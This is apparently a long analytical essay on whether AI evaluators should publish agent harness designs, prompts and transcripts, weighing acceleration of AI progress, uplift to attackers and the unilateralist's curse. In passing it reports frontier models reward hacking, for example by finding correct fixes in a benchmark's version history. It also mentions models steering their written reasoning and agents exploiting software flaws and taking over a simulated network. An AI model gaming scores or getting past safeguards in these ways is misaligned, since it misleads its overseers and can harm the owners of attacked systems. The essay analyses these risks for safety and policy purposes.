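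Christiano's second premise fits design details themselves badly. A politician learns little from an account of how an agent manages its memory, but someone who builds agents may learn a lot. Anthropic made a similar judgment when it redacted details in METR's November report about what was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that these details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reasoning may not apply to an ordinary evaluation report, because a leading laboratory's secrets are worth far more to a competitor than a small harness improvement.

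### How much weight the ratio of 5 to 10 can bear

Christiano called his ratio of benefit to harm a wild guess. If better understanding cut the risk by 20%, a ratio between 5 and 10 would mean that the extra speed added back 2 to 4 percentage points. Elsewhere in the essay he mentions a reduction of 15–30%. If he meant that acceleration cancels that share of the benefit, the ratio would be roughly between 3 and 7. Either way, the benefit would be several times the harm.

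Christiano's ratio of benefit to harm is for information about AI capabilities in general, and it may not hold for design details. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing an agent's score brings 100 units of benefit and 10 of harm. Publishing the harness code as well adds 5 units of benefit, because a few more readers can check the score, and 8 of harm. Together, the ratio is 105 to 18, or nearly 6, which is within Christiano's range even though publishing the code did more harm than good.

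This is why Christiano's condition about inseparable results matters. If nobody will believe the score without seeing the harness, withholding the code loses most of the 100 units, and publishing it is clearly worthwhile. If people would believe the score anyway, publishing the code has to be justified by the value of the code itself.

The ratio also depends on whether people act on what they learn. If Soares is right that nobody knows what to do with the information, the benefit could be close to zero, and even a small acceleration would outweigh it.

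### Agents built from readable steps

Christiano's fourth premise was that progress on agents is safer than progress on the models inside them. A harness gets one step at a time from a model, and people can read each step. The model proposes steps that a person would probably approve of, instead of doing whatever raises a measured score. A better harness also lets a smaller model do the same work. Christiano thought smaller models were less likely to be deceptive, which means behaving well in training while pursuing other goals.

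Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought sharing information about capabilities was probably still good, but rejected this premise. He expected developers to train agents end to end, by letting them attempt long tasks in complicated environments and rewarding success. Such agents would do more of their planning internally, where nobody could read it. Habryka considered this one of the least safe ways to build agents.

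Christiano replied that he was defending better harnesses, not end-to-end training. He expected the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after written reasoning or tool use to keep growing. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked, and he thought that agents trained this way would still use steps that looked readable.

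He was right about written reasoning and wrong about training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026. They compare pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training, with a general index of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
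| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, started from almost the same level as GPT-4o but ended up far ahead of it. GPT-4.5 started from a higher level but ended up behind both. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward), as Habryka had expected.

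Christiano also thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. In 2025, METR reported reward hacking in recent frontier models. The Claude model that found correct fixes in SWE-bench Pro's version history did much the same thing. Kaplan warns that flawed training rewards can directly teach agents to chase scores.

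People also can't count on agents' reasoning staying readable. In the podcast episode *The most important graph in AI right now*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, noted that models reasoned badly unless they did it "out loud in English", and warned that this might change. According to IT之家, Kaplan concedes that more capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked.

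There is also some evidence that larger models behave better, which is unexpected given Christiano's premise. On Anthropic's automated misalignment tests, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. These scores are not a fair test of his premise, because he was comparing a small model in a good harness with a large model of equal ability. The larger models may also behave better partly because they more often notice they are being tested.

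People can still read and edit a harness, so publishing a better one is probably less worrying than publishing a better training method. But Christiano hoped that better harnesses would replace some end-to-end training, whereas developers now use both, and a harness improvement mostly adds to what training has already achieved.

### Using up the easy improvements

In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. Christiano worried that if they were investing only millions in agents, existing models would have a lot of unused ability, called an overhang, that cheap harness work could release. Agents might improve very quickly once investment in them rose, at a time when the underlying models were more dangerous, so it could be safer to make the easy improvements early.

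Some simple arithmetic shows what this argument needs. Suppose that publishing an improvement speeds up AI by one day, so that society loses a day of preparation now. Because someone has already made the easy improvement, later progress is slower, and society gets back *r* days. If each of those later days is worth *w* times as much as a day now, the net effect, measured in present days, is:

*wr* − 1

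Christiano guessed that *r* was 0.5, and was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He guessed that *w* was about 2, because once AI was more powerful, safety researchers would have real failures to study and governments would be more attentive. With his guesses, the net effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does no net harm or good. The table shows how much the result depends on the guesses.

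| Days given back (*r*) | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Speeding up AI is harmless only if *r* is at least 1/*w*. Christiano thought *w* could be much higher than 2, especially for policy work, so he leaned slightly toward thinking better agents were good. Still, he was hesitant about anyone deliberately speeding up agents to improve safety.

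One commenter pointed out that people who work on agents now will be better at building powerful ones later. If practice matters enough, early work slows later progress by less, or even speeds it up. Christiano had heard similar arguments about momentum and thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against them. Another commenter noted that the calculation assumes the next big jump in ability won't itself be a catastrophe, since slower progress after a catastrophe is worth nothing.

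Both of Christiano's guesses look too high for 2026. He observed that *r* must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by one day makes AI arrive one day earlier. *r* is positive in neglected areas, where investment can still grow, and negative in crowded ones. Harness design is no longer neglected. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) names general-purpose models and harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code as the two areas behind most current activity in AI.

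*w* has probably fallen too. Christiano expected time to become more valuable as AI became more powerful. AI is now much more powerful than it was in 2023, so some of the valuable later days he wanted to save are happening now. If *w* is 1 and *r* is 0, each day of acceleration loses a full day.

But a single publication is unlikely to speed up AI by a whole day. If it speeds up AI by *d* days, the net effect is *d*(*wr* − 1). In a crowded field, *d* should be very small because many other people are looking for the same improvement. So growing investment in harnesses has weakened Christiano's argument, but it has also reduced the harm that the argument was meant to excuse.

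### The evaluator's dilemma

Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, argued in 2025 that the overhang was still large. In his view, companies move on to the next model before they understand the current one, so later prompts and harnesses keep revealing abilities nobody had noticed. A safety rule that applies only once a model reaches some level of ability may therefore take effect too late.

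Alfour thought METR's work was bad regardless of how well it did elicitation. He argued that evaluators such as METR miss what models can do and give people false confidence if they do elicitation poorly, and do developers' work for them if they do it well and publish it.

In the same thread, another participant replied that harnesses mattered too little for either problem to be serious. He said METR had worked hard to raise agents' scores on its own tasks and had beaten many of the commercial harnesses of the time, but would have gained more by waiting six months for better-trained models. He also cited Claude Opus 4's scores on a standard programming benchmark, which were 67% in a minimal harness with only a command line and 74% otherwise. If these figures are typical, an evaluator with a decent harness will underestimate a model only slightly, and publishing the harness's design will give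 developers little help. Alfour answered that products like Claude Code and Cursor exist for a reason, and that METR was a poor guide to their value because it isn't in the business of building coding agents.

METR's comparison in February 2026 supported the reply, since neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than METR's own harnesses. But the reply is most convincing for programming, where companies have put great effort into training and harnesses. Another participant thought that agents did worse at running a small shop or using a web browser largely because less work had gone into eliciting those abilities. Anthropic had written that better prompts and business tools would probably fix many of the mistakes its shopkeeping agent made. The dilemma is real for tasks like these, where a good harness could both change the result and be new to developers.

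Alfour's dilemma also leaves out the option of doing the elicitation well and publishing only the score.

### What would have happened anyway

How much a publication speeds up AI depends on what would have happened without it. A commenter on Christiano's essay thought this should be the main question. Testing an agent that someone is about to build anyway does little harm, while building a better one that nobody else would have tried is much more worrying. However, evaluators have to guess in advance which case they are in.

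The best-documented case is Auto-GPT. A description of ARC Evals' tests in the document OpenAI published with GPT-4 inspired Toran Bruce Richards to create it. *Managing risks of our own work*, which Beth Barnes posted for ARC Evals in August 2023, treats this as proof that the team's work could advance agents. But the team thought someone would soon have built a similar project anyway, partly because LangChain, a toolkit for building applications such as agents, had appeared independently before ARC Evals published anything.

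The idea of the test inspired Richards. ARC Evals had not released any code, so its later decision to withhold code and transcripts could not have prevented an episode like this one. The team could have prevented it only by keeping quiet about testing agents at all, which would have meant giving up most of the benefits that Christiano described.

Christiano also pointed to chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it earlier. Examples like these may make independent discovery seem more common than it is, because nobody can list the ideas that only one person found and kept secret.

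Thomas Broadley, a software developer, reproduced ARC Evals' results before he joined its staff. He had spent only two or three hours improving the prompt, and he thought any programmer could easily reproduce his agent, but he hesitated to release the code because he didn't want to advance agents by accident. One person suggested publishing the test but not the agent, which would give other researchers most of the benefit. Another thought his agent would get little attention because so many startups were already promoting theirs. A third warned that when each person decides alone whether to publish, the most optimistic one ends up deciding for everybody. Broadley's agent later became public as part of METR's task workbench.

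By 2026, withholding an ordinary harness would have achieved even less. Several capable harnesses are open source, including OpenCode, Goose and METR's own, and people also describe experimental designs in public. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists agents for the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3, with their scores, costs and a summary of how each works. One entry from July 2026, by a team using NVIDIA's agent software, scored 85.1% for $332. According to its summary, the agent writes reusable code to model each game and saves what it learns in memory or text files. Another entry scored 99.0% for $400.

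Software can now look for design improvements too, as Li and colleagues' optimizer did. In OPINE-World, a system on the ARC Prize leaderboard, one agent plays the game while another rewrites and tests a simulation of it, which the system uses for planning. If a model can find a good design in a few rounds, keeping that design secret may delay other people only briefly.

If every laboratory relies on this argument and releases something because it expects the others to, they may all release things that none would have released alone. The argument is safer when others have already published something similar, as they had in Broadley's case.

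### Whether small gains add up

A hundred small improvements might add up to a large one. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms, not just more computing power. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms' share of progress at perhaps 60% or 80%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

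At that rate, a 5% gain in efficiency equals about ten days of progress, since ln(1.05)/ln(6) × 365 ≈ 10. Ten such gains would compound to 63%, or about 99 days. Evaluators who published ten small improvements could therefore have a serious effect, if the improvements worked together and nobody else would have found them.

Harness improvements probably don't combine this well. The gains that Li and colleagues found did not carry over to unrelated tasks, and Claude Code's extra features gave it no clear advantage over METR's simple loop. Most harness improvements also don't stay secret for long. If another team would have found the same 5% gain a month later, publishing it puts the field ten days ahead for that month and makes little difference after that.

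It is also unclear how much of the measured progress comes from harnesses. Kaplan's examples are of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. But better harnesses may have contributed to what looks like progress in models, and none of these sources separates the two effects.

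Harnesses could also speed up AI indirectly by making agents more useful to AI researchers. thezvi quotes METR's conclusion that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But overall AI progress speeds up less than engineering does, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. At that ratio, a harness that made engineers 5% faster would speed up AI progress by between 1% and 2%, and only if the leading laboratories adopted it and didn't already have something as good.

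A commenter on Christiano's essay asked what should happen if an evaluator found a large improvement by accident. Christiano's argument for publishing design details covers only small improvements, and OpenAI's two settings for ARC-AGI-3 show that a simple change can produce a large one. An evaluator who finds one will at least have measured its effect before deciding whether to publish.

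## Whether publishing agent details helps people cause harm

A criminal could read an evaluation report, copy the agent and use it to break into a company's network. The design details may help the criminal even if the leading laboratories already know them. This worry is separate from the one about speeding up AI, because it concerns different readers and a more specific harm.

The usual measure of this danger is uplift, meaning how much more harm a person could do with the publication than with what is already available. A dangerous agent can give very little uplift if a free one works almost as well. Uplift also depends on the reader. A skilled criminal group can write its own harness, and a person with no technical skill may not manage to run one. People who can run an agent but couldn't have designed it gain the most. There are probably fewer of them than in 2023, since anyone with a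 coding agent can now ask it to write a harness.

### Ideas, data and attention

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes several forms. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a well-prepared person can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public, because an adversary who learns which of the countless ways to do harm experts fear most can skip much of the search.

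A score is mostly an idea hazard, because it shows what is possible but contains no instructions. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) repeat a saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built. They worry that striking results could likewise encourage investment in weapons or hacking programs.

Harness code and full prompts are data, while an account of an agent's strengths and weaknesses is closer to an idea.

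A raw transcript can be the most dangerous detail to publish, mainly because it can contain a working attack, not because it reveals the harness. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, so a full transcript of a success could show how to attack a product that people use, even with the prompts removed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest class. Readers can understand those numbers without seeing any transcripts.

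Holding something back can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the secret is valuable. An evaluator could avoid this by omitting material without saying so, but readers would then not know that anything was missing. ARC Evals announced its redactions and described them in general terms. This was more honest and probably added little risk, since a missing prompt attracts little interest when public agents do similar work.

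### Elicitation as a hazard of testing

Shevlane and colleagues were 21 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and Christiano was one of them. They wanted evaluators to look hard for dangerous abilities, using prompts or further training to bring out what a model doesn't show at first, and to test models with tools as well as without. They also recognized that this work creates hazards of its own. Besides the results, they list three things that could help the wrong people:

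- test datasets, because someone could train a model on them
- elicitation techniques, because they may work on similar models
- models that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous

They recommend particular caution about elicitation techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. Difficulty of discovery is a reasonable proxy for uplift, because an attacker probably doesn't yet have a technique that took an expert three months to discover. By this rule, ARC Evals had little reason to hide an instruction telling the agent to print its variables.

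The rule is less reliable for techniques that are easy to find and have large effects, such as OpenAI's two settings for ARC-AGI-3. It also measures the effort spent finding the technique, but the effort an attacker would need is what matters. The difference between the two may be growing now that models can improve harnesses by themselves, because an attacker may be able to replace three months of an expert's work with a few days of computer time.

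Christiano's support for this advice is consistent with his essay. The essay defended sharing information about agents in general, while the advice concerns techniques for bringing out abilities such as hacking and weapons design. But a better way to manage an agent's memory fits both categories, because it helps with nearly any long task.

### A withheld prompt and a dispute that outsiders couldn't settle

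In April 2024, four computer scientists at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could break into real software (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). They collected 15 known flaws, mostly in open-source programs, and rebuilt the affected systems in isolation. The flaws were "one-day" vulnerabilities, meaning they were public but some users had not yet installed the fix. The agent received a public description of each flaw and had to exploit it.

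GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, the widely reported 87%. A flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts worked, and the success rate for a single attempt was 40%. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15, or 7%, although it correctly identified five. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two standard security scanners exploited none, though the scanners couldn't test for some of these kinds of flaws.

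The agent was a simple 91-line ReAct loop, built with a public toolkit and given access to a web browser, web search, a command line and a few other tools. Fang and colleagues described all of this but withheld the prompt. They had shown OpenAI their findings before publication, and OpenAI asked them not to release the prompt. According to Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own*, OpenAI wanted to keep bad actors from repeating the experiment. Daniel Kang, one of the four researchers, told Axios that the research technically broke GPT-4's terms of service and could have got the group banned, so the group had a practical reason to comply as well as an ethical one. The group offered the prompt to people who asked for it.

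Ten days later, the security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the conclusion in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He had found public, working exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the official database entry for each flaw linked to them. Since the agent could search the web, he argued, it had probably found these exploits and adapted them. That would make it useful automation, but not something that could work out an attack from a description. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploit contained.

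Rohlf tested only one flaw, so his test is weak evidence. His objection is still a good one, and nothing in the paper answers it. The fall from 87% to 7% would be expected if GPT-4 was reasoning from the description, but also if it was searching for exploits, because without the description it wouldn't know which exploit to search for.

Rohlf complained that nobody could check the result because the group had released no prompts, code or model outputs, though he doesn't mention asking for the prompt. Of the three, the prompt would have helped least. The paper already gives the gist of its 1,056 tokens, which encouraged the agent to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. The dispute was about which web pages the agent had read, and a record of those pages would have settled much of it. Another run with web search switched off would have helped even more, and the group could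 have reported the result without releasing anything. The finding was hard to believe without more detail, but readers didn't need the part that OpenAI wanted hidden.

Without the missing material, outsiders also could not judge whether the secrecy was worthwhile. If Rohlf was right, an attacker could have followed the same links as the agent, so withholding the prompt protected almost nothing. He thought releasing everything would have endangered nobody, that defenders should assume criminals have similar tools, and that secrecy mainly deprives defenders. If Fang and colleagues were right about GPT-4's abilities, withholding the prompt gave more protection.

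Their own paper contains some evidence that it was. Mary Phuong, a co-author of *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and other colleagues had recently tested hacking agents and apparently got much worse results. Fang and colleagues guessed that the prompt was the main reason for the difference, but said they couldn't tell because Phuong's group had not released its agent's details. If they guessed correctly, their prompt was more useful to attackers and also more important to researchers comparing the two studies.

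They were more open about the agent's weaknesses. They wrote that the agent tended to pick one type of attack and stick to it, and suggested that a planning component and subagents would help. ARC Evals had withheld its longer account of strengths and weaknesses, and this case suggests that such accounts matter. Two months later, all four researchers helped write a follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), which tested a team of agents on 14 real flaws. The team did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier designs. Other people could have taken the same step from the published diagnosis, even without the prompt.

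Kang told Axios that the paper was meant to show a trend, not to make strong claims about what agents could already do. The trend has continued. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview used 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser to build eight working exploits by itself. Rohlf's criticism of the 2024 experiment is still valid, but his view that language models posed no real danger to security applied to that year's models.

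### What a chemistry team and a benchmark team chose

In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (*Nature*, December 2023), Daniil Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist, a GPT-4 agent that could search the web, read the documentation for laboratory equipment, write code and carry out chemical reactions. Citing safety concerns, they said they would release the full data, code and prompts only after the United States had developed regulations for AI. Until then, they offered a simplified version of the agent and the outputs used in their measurements.

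They also let the journal's reviewers use the original system, so someone independent could check the claims before publication. Fang and colleagues' paper had no comparable check when Rohlf read it. The team's condition for release is less satisfactory, because they didn't specify which regulations would be enough, and so it is hard to know when they should publish. They also wrote that other people could reproduce the outcomes with existing agent frameworks, which suggests that the withheld code would give attackers little extra help. A harness also supplies less of what an attacker needs in chemistry than in hacking, because it can't provide restricted materials or a laboratory.

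Cybench, a 2024 benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, released its agent along with the tasks and the records of the agent's runs. Its ethics statement gives several reasons: defenders can use the same agents to test their own systems, the added risk is small because other groups have released similar work, regulators need evidence, and other researchers need to reproduce the results.

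Only the point about similar work is directly about uplift. Cybench's tasks were also safer to publish for a reason the statement doesn't give. They are competition puzzles, usually with published solutions, and solving one gives an attacker no way into a system that anybody relies on. Fang and colleagues used flaws in real software, so part of the difference between the two decisions comes from the tests rather than from disagreement about openness. The same safety doesn't extend to the agent, because a harness that solves competition tasks can also run against real targets.

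### When a better harness makes a difference

How much an attacker gains from a better harness depends on what the model can do without one. If the model already succeeds some of the time, and failed attempts cost little, a better harness mainly saves money. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker will spend about *c*/*p* per success. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, an attempt cost $3.52 and succeeded 40% of the time, so a success cost $8.80. A harness that doubled the success rate would have lowered this to $4.40. That saving would not make a harmless person dangerous, though it might matter to someone attacking thousands of systems.

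The formula's result is very different when *p* is close to zero. An attacker whose agent never succeeds can't fix that by trying again, so a harness that raises the success rate from 0% to 10% gives the attacker a new ability. Failed attempts may also alert a defender, leaving the attacker only one or two chances, and reliability then matters much more. The harness details most worth withholding are therefore those that let a model do something dangerous that it can't do at all in a simple loop.

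For some kinds of hacking, the best models have already passed that point. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which two OpenAI models had to take over a simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier, easier network, this one had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the easier network, in three of ten attempts.

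News reports on the test describe many of its conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents started on a machine connected to the network, had no login details for the target systems, and were given only the objective. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders, and some of its software was out of date. A setup error also gave the agents more access than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and that internet access was off.

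Readers can use these conditions to judge most of what they would otherwise need harness details to judge. The internet was off, so the agents could not have looked up an attack during the run, and Rohlf's main objection to the 2024 paper doesn't apply. The models succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows that they have the ability, whatever harness they used. The setup error and the lack of defenders limit what the result implies about real companies, and readers can account for both without being able to rebuild the agent.

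AISI said that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes its description of the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI tested what the models could do alone. It did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker, and its results give no direct evidence about what publishing a harness would add.

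It does suggest that a better harness would add little on this network. The success rate can't rise above 100%, and halving the cost would save an attacker $84 per run. Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra had already cut the median cost by 61%. A better harness could help much more on a network with alert defenders, where the agents might fail.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid the problem by using a plain harness, because the results then reveal no design worth copying. AISI used a simple harness for a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, though its reason was not secrecy. It acknowledged that this setup understates what models can do, but success rates would otherwise have been too high to measure time horizons. The drawback is that evaluators using a plain harness may miss a danger they would find with a better one.

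Defenders also needed the test result more than the details of the agent's design. After the test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to install security fixes within hours instead of days. It thought the newest models could perhaps take over some British company networks, but did not claim that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization. None of its main advice depends on how AISI's agent managed its memory.

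### Refusals and open models

The prompts evaluators use to get past a model's refusals may have become more sensitive since 2023. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around those safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A prompt that reliably gets past the refusals would give an attacker access to abilities the model already has, and could be far more useful to them than any improvement to the loop around the model.

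Publishing a trick like the one ARC Evals used to get past refusals in 2023 would be much more dangerous if it worked on a 2026 model, because the newer model can do more. Evaluators who receive a version of the model without safeguards don't need such tricks, so their prompts may be safer to release.

These safeguards do much less to restrain someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. A harness published today will still be available then, and people will be able to run it on a model that no company monitors.

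This makes early publication somewhat riskier than it would appear from a test on today's closed models, but it also limits what withholding can achieve. If an open model can't quite carry out an attack in a simple loop, a better harness may let an attacker do it now instead of waiting for the next model. Once a later open model succeeds in the simple loop, keeping the harness secret no longer prevents that attack. At the current pace, withholding may delay the attack by only a few months. That could still be valuable if defenders use the time to repair their systems, but it helps little if they don't know they need to.

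## Who should decide when experts disagree

Several teams can discover the same harness improvement or working attack, and any one of them can publish it. If they disagree about whether publishing is safe, the least worried team can go ahead even if most of the others object. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse and showed that it arises even when everyone means well and nobody is biased.

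### How the most optimistic group decides

Suppose ten research groups hold the same finding, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each group judges the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one group releases the finding is therefore

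1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If each of *N* groups independently has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 10%, the chance of release is 27% with three groups and 88% with twenty.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each group's estimate of the value of a release is the true value plus a random error. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so their average is roughly right. But whether a release happens depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high when there are many groups. Auction winners tend to overpay for the same reason.

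The unilateralist's curse is worst when the harm from publishing is small compared with the typical error in estimating it. If the errors follow a bell curve and the harm is one standard deviation, each group has a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication harmless. With four groups deciding independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%. Agent design details probably fall in this range, since informed people disagree about whether publishing them does any harm.

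By the same arithmetic, a useful report is more likely to be withheld when any one group can block its release. If each of ten reviewers can veto the report and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. The table shows what happens under rules between these extremes.

| Approvals needed, out of ten | Chance of releasing a harmful finding | Chance of blocking a useful one |
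|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | almost zero |
| 2 | 26% | almost zero |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 9 | almost zero | 26% |
| 10 | almost zero | 65% |

Requiring a second opinion cuts the risk of a harmful release by more than half, and a majority vote makes both mistakes rare. But these figures assume the groups err independently. If all ten took their opinion from the same essay, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of either mistake would be 10% under every rule. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* made a similar point about a majority whose members all follow one guru.

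AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the views of about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend. In written answers, some called their field small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few leading thinkers.

The model also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. A company may publish a design to attract customers or withhold it to protect a trade secret, and correcting for honest mistakes won't change either motive. The curse therefore describes nonprofit evaluators better than it describes the companies they evaluate.

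### What the remedies cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this situation should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the bias.

The groups could start by sharing their evidence and reasons, but this takes time, and they may not know about each other. The discussion may also reveal the information they are deciding whether to publish. For example, a laboratory that has found a better way to manage an agent's memory can't get a rival's informed opinion about publishing the method without telling the rival what it is.

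A group can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. It assumes that its estimate is the most optimistic one and asks whether publishing would still look worthwhile. In one version of the model, each of two groups should act only if its estimated benefit is at least 0.54 times the standard deviation of the error in such estimates. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. But a group has to guess how many others hold the same information, and it can seldom reduce the value of publishing to one number.

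One group's caution also achieves little if the others don't follow. In the example with ten groups, if one group resolves never to publish, the chance of release falls only from 65% to 61%.

Experts can also keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism, though everyone would bear the consequences of that person's mistakes. Laws and institutions are more sensible authorities, but a national law may only shift the problem to countries, with the most permissive one deciding. Internal policies at companies and nonprofits have the same limit. METR's six levels of confidentiality, for example, can restrain an overoptimistic employee but not another organization.

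A majority vote would work well in the model, but somebody has to decide who votes. If only people who could release the information vote, the result may favor release, since people who never learned to build strong agents because they thought it was dangerous would have no say. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, and excluding anyone who plans to ignore the result.

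Where a vote is impractical, each group could publish only if it expects that a majority would vote to approve. This takes little effort, but people can misjudge their colleagues' opinions. Alignment researchers generally told AE Studio that they disagreed with a ban on alignment research that might also make AI more capable, but they wrongly expected their colleagues to see alignment and capabilities work as incompatible. A researcher relying on an imagined vote would have predicted too much opposition and might have withheld useful work.

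All these remedies may also suppress valuable dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants to stop a release should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. But they add that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that modern science rewards originality and being first, so researchers may now need more restraint than before.

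In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that the curse calls for extra caution when no later safeguard exists to catch the dangers, especially with new technologies that carry a small risk of disaster. He gave future AI as an example, though not the AI of 2016. By contrast, a chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. A published harness resembles his dangerous cases in one respect, because nobody runs a safety trial between its publication and its use.

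### Ajeya Cotra's survey

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra tried to find out whether the unilateralist's curse applied to a decision she was about to make. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted to pay researchers to measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected this work to bring powerful AI sooner but thought its benefits outweighed that harm.

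Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Thirty replied. Setting aside what else the money could do, 11 thought the project was positive, 14 leaned positive, 4 had no idea, 1 leaned negative and none chose the firmly negative option. When Cotra asked separately about their first instincts, 11 of the 30 said they felt torn.

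Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the project, supporters would have outnumbered opponents 25 to 18. Other weaknesses are harder to rule out. Cotra chose the sample, her email began by saying she wanted to launch the project, and the survey was not anonymous. One forum commenter thought an independent party should have run the survey, given her influence over funding in the field. Christiano, her husband, was among those who replied, though one vote hardly matters with a majority this large.

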